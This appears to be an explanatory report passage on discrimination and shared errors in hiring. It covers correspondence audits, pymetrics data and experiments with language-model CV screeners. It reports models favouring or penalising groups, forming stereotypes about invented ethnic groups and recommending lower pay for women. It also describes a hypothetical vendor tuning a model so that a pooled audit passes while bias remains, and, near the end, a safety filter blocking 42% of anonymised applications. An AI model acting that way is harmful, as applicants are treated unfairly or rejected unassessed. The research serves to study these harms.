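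| Share of the total gap at the most biased fifth of firms | 46% | 56%, counting gaps in either direction |
| Firms identified individually, with 5% expected false alarms | 23, all against Black names | 1, against male names |

Employers as a whole contacted men and women equally often, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The estimated gap averaged 6.1 points against men at the four apparel retailers and 3.4 points against women at two wholesalers of durable goods. Because the gaps cancel out across firms, a pooled test would show an impact ratio of almost exactly 1.

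The evidence for bias against men is stronger than the evidence for bias against women, which is borderline (p = 0.05). Most firms had little or no gender gap. The researchers estimate that at least 17% of firms discriminated by gender, but they could confidently identify only one of them, an apparel retailer.

Gender effects also offset each other across race. A female name raised the contact rate by 0.7 percentage points for White applicants and lowered it by 0.7 percentage points for Black applicants. Each effect is marginally significant, but the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

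Opposite biases may also cancel out inside a firm. Comparing jobs at the same company, Kline and colleagues found that employers tended to favour women for work with customers and men for manual work. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for differences between firms, but it suggests that an employer could pass a test that pools its applications while treating men and women differently in particular jobs. They also cite two studies, one using data from Mexico and the other from Switzerland, in which employers favoured men for some jobs and women for others.

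For race, the experiment found dilution instead. The firms differed greatly in how much they favoured White names, but there was no good evidence that any favoured Black names. The estimated gap averaged 4.0 points at eight car dealers and car-service companies, compared with 1.0 at five banks and credit companies. The pattern resembles the pymetrics results for Black applicants, which dilution could also explain.

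### Identifying firms and single jobs

Kline and colleagues used a less strict version of the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to identify the 23 firms that discriminated against Black applicants. The standard version allows for the possibility that every firm is fair. But fair firms produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the number of high p-values limits how many fair firms there can be. For race, the estimated limit was 39% of the 108 firms, or about 42.

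The last firm on the list has a p-value of 0.0257. Of 42 fair firms, about 1.1 would have a p-value that low by chance, which is 4.7% of the 23 firms identified. The standard correction, applied to the published p-values, would identify only 15. Auditors of a vendor with hundreds of positions could use the same method if they have enough positions to estimate the limit well.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) named the firms in a follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card*, and graded 97 of them. They left out 11 firms that had very low contact rates or too few jobs in the sample. Their method ranks one firm below another only if that order is sufficiently likely (roughly 80% for a single pair), given the data and the estimated pattern across all firms. Firms too close to rank share a grade.

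When grades were adjusted for industry, nine firms received the worst grade for race, and on average they contacted White applicants 23% more often than Black applicants. The gender grades, which were not adjusted for industry, put four firms in groups that strongly favour men and four in a group that strongly favours women. The average gap at these eight firms was at least 34 log points, which corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.71 against the disfavoured sex. Cancellation can therefore hide gaps large enough to fail the four-fifths rule, though at a small minority of firms.

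#### How many jobs discriminate

With at most eight applications per job, the researchers could rarely tell whether a single job discriminated. They could still calculate a minimum share of discriminating jobs from the average gap and the variation between jobs:

minimum share = average² / (average² + variance)

The average gap was 2.0 points, and the standard deviation between jobs was 7.3 points after removing noise. With these figures, the formula gives a minimum share of discriminating jobs of about 7%. The share would be that low only if each of those jobs had a gap of about 29 points and the rest had none. If the gaps at discriminating jobs differed in size, more jobs would have to discriminate. Among the 23 identified firms, the minimum share is 20%.

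Bommasani and colleagues cite this result beside their finding that 10.62% of pymetrics positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. They write that 7% of positions in the experiment discriminated, but the experiment showed that at least 7% did. The two figures also measure different things. The 7% refers to jobs where a name changed the outcome, while the 10.62% refers to positions where groups of real people passed at significantly different rates for any reason.

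### Whether hiring software caused the gaps

Of the 108 firms, 83 ran their job sites on another company's platform. If platforms caused the differences in discrimination between firms, firms using the same platform should have similar gaps. Kline and colleagues found some similarity for race but report that platforms explain only 0.1% of the variation between firms. That figure has a misplaced decimal point. The standard deviations in their tables, 0.0059 between platforms and 0.0185 between firms, give (0.0059 / 0.0185)², or about 10%. For gender, the same calculation gives under 1%.

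Platforms therefore explain a modest part of the racial differences and almost none of the opposite gender gaps. But the experiment was poorly suited to detecting bias in assessments. If an employer required a personality test or similar assessment, the researchers supplied passing answers, so the experiment did not capture any group differences in how real people perform on such tests.

Firms that contacted applicants from fewer phone numbers, a sign of centralised hiring, had much smaller racial gaps. Kline and colleagues suggest that fixed rules may leave less room for individual prejudice. If so, centralisation could reduce one kind of bias even when it makes rejections more alike. But the finding is a correlation, and centralised firms may differ in other ways.

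### Systemic rejection in the same data

Bommasani and colleagues also used the experiment to test whether ordinary hiring, even without a single vendor, rejects the same people more often than independent decisions would. The researchers had not sent the same CV to many employers, so Bommasani and colleagues counted applications as coming from one "applicant" if they shared a first and last name, race, gender, age group (over or under 40), associate degree status, club memberships and pronouns.

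This produced nearly 17,000 "applicants", about half of them with a single application. The table gives some of the results for the others:

| Applications | "Applicants" | Expected to receive no contact if decisions were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

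Some observed rates are above the baseline and others are below it, and the overall difference is no larger than chance would produce (chi-squared 20.05, p = 0.69). But at pymetrics, systemic rejection was well above the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess "may be a distinctive feature of centralized algorithmic assessment systems". They also make the stronger claim that their data show algorithmic monoculture producing "qualitatively different labor market dynamics".

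They list several differences between the datasets:

- Employers contacted 23 to 25% of the fictitious applicants, while about 50% of applications passed the pymetrics screening.
- The experiment covered only entry-level jobs, while pymetrics positions ranged up to director.
- The fictitious applicants lived near the US jobs they applied for, while pymetrics screened people worldwide.
- Every pymetrics applicant faced algorithmic screening. In the experiment, some employers probably used it and others did not, and those that did probably used different vendors.

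They argue, reasonably, that the difference in pass rates cannot by itself explain the contrasting results, because the baseline adjusts for it. But the list omits the most important difference, which is that the fictitious applicants had almost no lasting differences in suitability.

### Why the fictitious applicants look independent

Systemic rejection exceeds the baseline when some people are consistently more likely to be rejected than others. A real applicant takes the same work history to every employer, whether that includes years of relevant experience or none. In the experiment, the computer drew a new work history, school and CV layout for each application, so two applications from the same "applicant" could list entirely different jobs. All the applicants were also meant to be plausible candidates.

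The traits that stayed the same had little effect on employers. Kline and colleagues (2024) estimate that contact rates for different first names had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point, much of it related to race. Applicants over 40 were 0.6 points less likely to be contacted, and an associate degree made no measurable difference. A standard deviation of 1 point would raise the expected rate of systemic rejection by less than a tenth of a percentage point at either four or ten applications, which no sample of this size could detect. By comparison, in the earlier illustration that nearly reproduced the pymetrics results, the chances of rejection had a standard deviation of 19 points.

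Human recruiters could produce a similar excess among real applicants. Suppose half of all applicants have a 10% chance of being contacted by any employer and half have a 38% chance. Each employer decides separately, and none uses software. About 40% of people who apply to four jobs would hear from nobody, compared with 33% if everyone had the average chance of 24%. Of those who apply to ten, 18% would hear from nobody, compared with 6%.

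The experiment had enough applications to detect differences of that size. Of the 375 "applicants" with 15 applications each, seven received no contact, compared with about six expected under the baseline and about 39 in the example with two kinds of applicant. But the design had removed the differences that could have produced the higher number.

The experiment could also have missed a complete monoculture. If all 108 firms had used one deterministic model to score work histories, the model could still have given the "same" applicant different results, because the applicant had a new history each time. It would have missed an assessment shared by all the firms too, because every applicant passed it. pymetrics, by contrast, reused stored gameplay, so the information about an applicant stayed the same.

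Two further features of the design reduced the chance of repeated rejection. Kline and colleagues never used the same name twice at one firm, so a fictitious applicant's applications all went to different employers. The number of applications per applicant also did not depend on earlier replies. The pymetrics data have neither safeguard.

The comparison is still a useful check on the method. When fictitious applicants have almost nothing lasting in common, the baseline predicts their results well, so the calculation does not create an excess where none should exist. This does not show that human screening of real applicants would match the baseline, because human decisions can also be correlated, as they were for the two dermatologists in the study by Toups and colleagues.

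Bommasani and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. They note that the experiment varied the other details in ways meant to keep the CVs equally appealing, and they say in their limitations that the lack of data on applicant quality affects their finding on systemic rejection. But they do not connect these points to the comparison. Jo, Garg and Raghavan make the underlying objection more generally, showing that apparent monoculture depends on how much variation between cases the baseline accounts for.

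### A comparison that would isolate the vendor

Researchers would need to follow the same people through different kinds of screening to separate the effect of a shared vendor from differences between applicants. They could compare pairs of employers that use the same vendor with pairs that use different vendors, for similar jobs. Suppose every employer rejects 40% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, 16% of applicants would be rejected by both employers in a pair. If that share were instead 25% for different-vendor pairs and 30% for same-vendor pairs, the five-point difference would be evidence of a vendor effect. The nine points between 16% and 25% would reflect suitability or errors that different vendors have in common.

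Adding employers whose recruiters read every application would show whether different recruiters' decisions match less often than decisions made by software. Without those employers, a study could measure the effect of sharing a vendor but not the effect of replacing human judgment with algorithms.

A modified correspondence study could test whether employers that use software to score CVs agree about the same applicants. Researchers would give each fictitious person one fixed work history, make some histories stronger than others, and send them to employers whose vendors they know. Employers would then be judging the same strengths and weaknesses in each person. The researchers would have to send few enough copies that no vendor noticed the experiment.

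Testing game-based screening would require real players, because a plausible gameplay record is harder to fabricate than a CV. Volunteers could take several vendors' assessments, repeat one on another day to show how much results vary between sessions, and have recruiters from different employers review their CVs.

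## Laboratory tests of models that share data or design

Researchers without access to a vendor's models can build their own. They can train models with and without shared data, or give twenty models the same CVs, then count how often all the models fail the same person. These tests can separate causes that were mixed together in the pymetrics records.

### Shared training data and shared base models

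In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues tested the "component-sharing hypothesis" that models with more parts in common will more often fail the same people. They measured this by the ratio of observed to expected joint failures.

To test the effect of sharing data, the researchers trained models to predict different things about the same people. With 1,000 German credit records, one model predicted whether a loan was good or bad and another predicted whether the loan exceeded 2,000. They did the same with their three models of US census data. In some runs, all the models learned from one sample of people, while in others each model learned from its own sample of the same size from the same source. They ran each comparison 25 times, with four types of model.

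Models trained on the same sample generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. Error rates were almost identical in the two groups, so an accuracy check would have missed the difference. There were exceptions, especially in the census data, where separate samples sometimes produced as much overlap or more. The effect also faded as the samples grew. The measure of overlap is unstable because very few people are failed by every model.

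The results for shared base models were less consistent. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that developers adapt to particular tasks. Bommasani and colleagues used one called CLIP to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. They either trained a simple classifier on top of CLIP, retrained all of CLIP, or trained a model of the same design from scratch. Under the hypothesis, the models trained from scratch should have overlapped least because they had no base model in common, but they overlapped most. The researchers suspect that these models learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training made the others less prone to this.

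With text, the simple classifiers on top of a shared model had the most overlap, as predicted. But a method that left 99.92% of the shared model's parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap as retraining all of them. The number of shared parameters is therefore a poor guide to how similar the decisions will be. Whether two vendors that build on the same language model reject the same applicants depends partly on how each adapts it.

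These experiments also counted every wrong prediction as a failure, including mistakes in a person's favour. An employer that wrongly advances someone has not excluded them, so the results apply to hiring only indirectly.

### Commercial services over three years

Toups and colleagues studied records from nine commercial services, sold by companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on eleven data sets. Each data set was classified by three of the services. On all eleven, those three failed together more often than independent services would.

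The records ran from 2020 to 2022, so the researchers could compare versions of each service over time. Improved versions rarely corrected the cases that every service had got wrong. When a service improved, cases that both its rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only about 10% of the improvement. On one set of reviews, Amazon's service gained about 300 correct answers in a year. It fixed 78 cases that both rivals had also got wrong, but newly failed on 78 others that both rivals got wrong, so the number of cases that no service got right did not change.

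Some shared failures are unsurprising, since a case that three services get wrong is probably harder than average. Toups and colleagues checked this with pictures of facial expressions that ten people had labeled. The services failed together more often on pictures the labelers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that almost all the labelers had labeled the same way.

In the test of AI models for skin lesions, agreement also depended on skin tone. On the darkest skin, the two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than the independence baseline predicts, and on the lightest, 1.5 points less often. The two dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. In Castera and colleagues' theoretical model, a difference in agreement between groups puts one group at a disadvantage. The skin test used only 656 images across three ranges of skin tone,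 but it shows that agreement between AI models can differ by group on real data.

Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared components caused the common failures, because the companies reveal too little about how they build their services.

### Language models' shared mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so employers that use different models may not get independent opinions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models for this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs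 that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

The 33% chance rate is calculated as if all wrong answers were equally tempting. If the three wrong answers instead attracted 70%, 20% and 10% of the errors, two unrelated models would agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others. The gap between 60% and 33% therefore overstates how much the models' shared design matters. This is consistent with Jo, Garg and Raghavan's finding that question difficulty explained most of the excess agreement in a similar set of models.

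Comparisons between pairs of models are more informative because every pair faced the same questions. Kim and colleagues estimated how agreement varied with the models' characteristics. On the smaller leaderboard, their estimates imply agreement of about 74% between two models from different companies if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points.

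More accurate models may share errors because they are converging, or because they make most of their errors on the hardest questions, where one wrong answer may be especially tempting. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error, since every good model would give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

Buyers cannot always tell which models are alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

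#### Twenty models and sixty CVs

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies score 60 real CVs against 30 real job descriptions. To estimate the models' errors, they rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and subtracted the human rating from each model's score. The errors of two models from different companies had an average correlation of about 0.65.

Noise in the human ratings could produce much of this correlation. If a human rates an applicant too low, every model's rating of that applicant appears too high. Even if the models' true errors were unrelated, their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.5 if the human ratings were as noisy as each model's.

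The test of systemic rejection, which needs no human ratings, simulates firms that each rank the applicants with one model and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms decided independently, 0.75²⁰ of applicants, or about 0.3%, would get no interview from any firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview anywhere.

If all 20 firms had used the same model, 75% of applicants would have got no interview. Using a mixture of models therefore prevented most of this exclusion, though far from all. If applicants' scores follow bell curves, a correlation of about 0.5 between any two models is enough to leave 20% with no interview. Exclusion was only slightly higher when all the firms used models from one company, or when they used the latest model from each company.

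The 20% is about 12 of the 60 CVs, and all the firms in a simulated market were filling the same job. Kim and colleagues point out that some of those applicants may have been plainly unsuitable. Twenty competent recruiters might also have rejected them. The researchers did not compare the models with recruiters, so the experiment shows how much language models agree but not whether they agree more than people do.

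#### When firms keep hiring until they fill their posts

Kim and colleagues then simulated complete job markets with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each hired one person, so half of the applicants went jobless however the firms ranked them. As Peng and Garg's theory predicts, the applicants who were hired did best when all the firms shared one model. They did worst when the firms ranked people at random.

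Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When the firms shared a model, applicants who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to be hired as those who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when the firms ranked people at random.

In a smaller market with human ratings, firms that shared one randomly chosen model were less successful at hiring the highest-rated applicants than firms that used a mix of models. Firms did best with the latest model from each developer, even though these models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen ones did. An employer that picked a less accurate model just to differ from other employers could therefore make worse hires.

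### Models that can decline to choose

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created a test with known right answers. They used language models to write pairs of CVs for real job descriptions. In some pairs, one candidate had one to three more relevant qualifications than the other, so a screener should prefer that candidate. In others, the two were equally qualified, so it should abstain. The researchers tested nine models, including some newer than those in Kim and colleagues' CV experiment.

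Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 96% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini did so 50 to 59% of the time when the candidates differed by a single qualification. For the median model, 93% of errors were failures to choose a candidate, and 7% were choices of the weaker one.

The researchers also measured how often pairs of models made the same error on software engineering jobs. When the models could abstain, the agreement rate was below the 1/3 that the researchers assumed would occur by chance. When the models had to choose, it was above 0.75 for the three strongest (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), compared with an assumed chance rate of 1/2. Castleman and colleagues contrast the low agreement when models could abstain with Kim and colleagues' finding of correlated errors.

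The two studies' baselines are not comparable. Kim and colleagues' baseline of 1/3 is based on the number of wrong answers, while Castleman and colleagues' baselines of 1/3 and 1/2 match the number of possible answers. A model that compares two unequal candidates and may abstain has three possible answers, but only two are wrong, so two models that both err at random would agree half the time. If the models cannot abstain, only one answer is wrong, so two models that both err always agree.

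The published rates also do not look like agreement rates among cases in which both models erred. If two unrelated models each made 93% of their errors by abstaining, they would agree in 0.93² + 0.07² = 87% of those cases, so a rate below a third would be very surprising. If the models had to choose, they would agree in all of those cases, yet some pairs had rates below 50%.

Castleman and colleagues may instead have counted all cases in which at least one model erred. On that measure, two independent models that are each wrong 5% of the time would make the same error in under 3% of those cases. Both results could then indicate correlated errors, including the one described as worse than chance. Until the researchers clarify the measure, the study is weak evidence that letting models abstain makes their mistakes more independent.

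Abstaining could still help applicants if employers send the undecided cases to recruiters. Even if all the models abstain on the same applicant, different recruiters might reach different decisions. If an employer treats an abstention as a rejection, the applicant gains nothing.

### Biases that different models have in common

Language models that share a bias could also shut out one group more than another. *Monocultural Biases* (September 2026) tested this with invented candidates whose profiles drew on online career data and signaled race, gender and age. It found that the models' correlated biases lead to unequal rates of systemic rejection in hiring.

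Even a small shared bias can have this effect. Suppose every employer's model passes 50% of group Y and 45% of group X. The impact ratio at each employer is 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But even if the decisions about each person are otherwise independent, 9.2% of X and 6.3% of Y will fail at all four employers if they apply to four. After ten applications, a member of X is about 2.6 times as likely as a member of Y to have failed everywhere. If half the employers favoured X and half favoured Y by the same amount, members of both groups who applied to equal numbers of each kind would be equally likely to fail everywhere.

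Developers who train their models in similar ways may give them the same bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared language models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions and conform to human preferences. Before this training, a candidate's demographic group had little effect on the models' hiring decisions. Afterwards, the models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. If most developers use similar methods, employers might not escape the bias by switching to another company's model.

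### Gender bias that depends on the job

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested whether language models favour men for some jobs and women for others. They gave six models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each advertisement, they asked the model which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", to interview. They then adjusted each model's cutoff so that the model chose women for exactly half of the advertisements, and measured how differently it distributed men and women across occupations.

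| Model | Women chosen | Women chosen with "Mr." and "Ms." in reverse order | Segregation index after adjustment to 50% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 33% |
| Qwen | 17.3% | 19.6% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 25% |
| Granite | 61.3% | 79.6% | 21% |
| Llama-3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 32% |
| Gemma | 87.3% | 99.2% | 38% |

Three of the six models chose women more often than men, and four did when the names were in reverse order, so the table does not support Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's summary that most of the models tend to favour men. Reversing the names took Ministral from almost never choosing the woman to almost always choosing her, so its overall rate reflects word order more than gender.

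The researchers looked most closely at Llama-3.1, which the order hardly affected. It chose women for 31% of advertisements in construction and 50% in personal care. Its choices followed familiar gender stereotypes, even when the advertisement did not request a man or a woman. But none of the rates the researchers report for broad occupations exceeded 50%, so no preference for women offset the preference for men. The impact ratio for women was about 0.45 in construction, 0.99 in personal care and 0.70 overall. Pooling diluted the bias in construction, but the overall figure would still fail the four-fifths rule.

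After the adjustment to 50%, models favor women in some occupations and men in others. The segregation index is zero if men and women get the same mix of occupations and 100% if no occupation goes to both. A model would have an index of 21% if it chose the woman for about 60% of advertisements in half of the market and about 40% in the other half. The impact ratio would be about 0.65 in each half, against men in the first and women in the second, but exactly 1 overall. With this many advertisements, chance could account for only about 4 percentage points of the index.

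None of the six models was balanced before the researchers changed the cutoff. The experiment therefore shows how a developer could produce cancellation, but not that it occurs without such a change. A vendor whose model failed a pooled gender audit might make the same adjustment, pass the next audit, and still steer men and women towards different work. After the adjustment, five of the six models also chose women for lower-paid jobs on average. The pay difference ranged from about 9% for Granite and Llama-3.1 to more than 50% for Ministral.

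### Preferences that point the same way in every job

Other experiments found a preference for women in nearly every job they tested. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, put male and female names on 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format and asked five models to score them from 1 to 10. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The preference appeared in both finance and healthcare, and for all four roles (finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse). Only Llama 3.3 showed no significant preference. The researchers also cite a study of 22 models and 70 professions that found a fairly consistent preference for women.

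A bias like this doesn't cancel out when results are pooled across jobs, so a pooled test would show its direction correctly. The gap might still be too small to violate the four-fifths rule, because a difference of 0.16 points changes the outcome only for applicants close to the cutoff.

The difference in method may partly explain why these results differ from Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's. The Indian experiment gave the models only two titles and a job advertisement, so gender was almost the only thing they could use to choose. The Japanese experiment gave them a full work history and did not make candidates compete. Stereotypes about jobs may have more influence when a model has little other information about the person.

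A model can also select women more often than men and still recommend lower pay for them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and found that women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical CVs. Yet most of the models recommended paying women less. An auditor who checked only selection rates would miss this pay gap, even if they calculated the rates for each job.

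#### An apparent reversal by race

In tests reported by Castleman and colleagues, some models appeared to favor Black candidates for one job and White candidates for another. When allowed to abstain, GPT-4o-mini chose the Black candidate over an equally qualified White one 42% of the time for nurse practitioner jobs, and chose the White candidate 21% of the time. For software engineering jobs, it chose the Black candidate 15% of the time and the White candidate 25%. Several other models showed a similar switch.

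However, all 27 software engineering figures in the race table are identical to those in the gender table. "W" stands for White in one table and women in the other, so someone probably copied the gender results by mistake. The finding that the models preferred White software engineers should not count as evidence until the researchers correct or confirm it.

The figures for wind turbine technicians don't have this problem, and they suggest a much weaker reversal. GPT-4o-mini chose White candidates 43% of the time and Black candidates 39%. If both jobs had equal weight, the total would still show its preference for Black nurse practitioners, so pooling comes closer to diluting the bias than to cancelling it.

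### Stereotypes about invented groups

Models can also develop new biases from experience. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago. Fifteen language models played a hiring game in which they assigned candidates to jobs and then learned whether each hire had succeeded. The candidates came from four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and all had the same chance of success in every job.

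The models nevertheless came to steer the groups into different jobs. People who had played the game earlier also did this, but less than the models. OpenAI's o3 separated the groups most sharply, and within a model family, newer and larger models tended to be more biased.

The cause is that the models experiment too little. Suppose the first Tufa doctor fails and the first Aima doctor succeeds, both by chance. A model that hires from the group with the better record will keep hiring Aima doctors and never collect the evidence that Tufa doctors do equally well. A model that learns better from past results can make this mistake more easily, because it acts on small differences that a weaker model would miss.

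A pooled fairness test could miss the result completely if each group got the same number of jobs overall. Pooling across employers could hide it too. Because early successes are random, one employer's model might learn to avoid Tufa doctors while another's learned to prefer them. If all the employers shared one model trained on their combined results, they would avoid or prefer the same group. Separate models would give Tufa doctors a chance somewhere but make the bias harder to see in a vendor's totals.

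Many screening tools do not update themselves after each hire, so they would not form stereotypes this quickly. Stereotypes could still form more slowly when a vendor trains models on a client's current employees, as pymetrics did, because applicants whom an earlier model screened out cannot become training examples for the next one.

### What changes when an employer uses the model

A laboratory result depends on the model and on the instructions, CVs and cutoff that the researchers gave it. In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and asked for the judgment in six ways. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When the models compared two candidates, the order of the CVs affected which one they chose. Unlike several of the earlier studies, Roy and colleagues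 found little or no bias from names that signaled race, ethnicity or caste.

A vendor using one of these models could therefore get results that differ from every published test. Outsiders usually do not know which model a vendor uses, what instructions the vendor gives it or where the employer sets the cutoff. They also cannot tell from a laboratory test how often recruiters overrule the scores.

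Most of the CVs in Castleman and colleagues' test were synthetic. When the researchers started from real CVs that people had posted on Reddit, the models picked the better-qualified software engineer 9 percentage points less often on average, mainly because they abstained more. In Kim and colleagues' test of systemic rejection, every applicant sought the same job at every firm. Real applicants choose where to apply, so the test exaggerates how often the same people would meet the same standards.

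Many of the bias experiments change a name or title, which an employer can remove. In the Japanese study, removing names eliminated nearly all of the preference for women, while an instruction to ignore gender made little difference. But bias could still enter through other details in a CV, such as membership of a women's professional association. When software replaced the names with a privacy marker, GPT-4o's safety filter unexpectedly blocked 42% of the applications from being evaluated. An employer that treated a missing score as a rejection would have turned those applicants away without assessing them.
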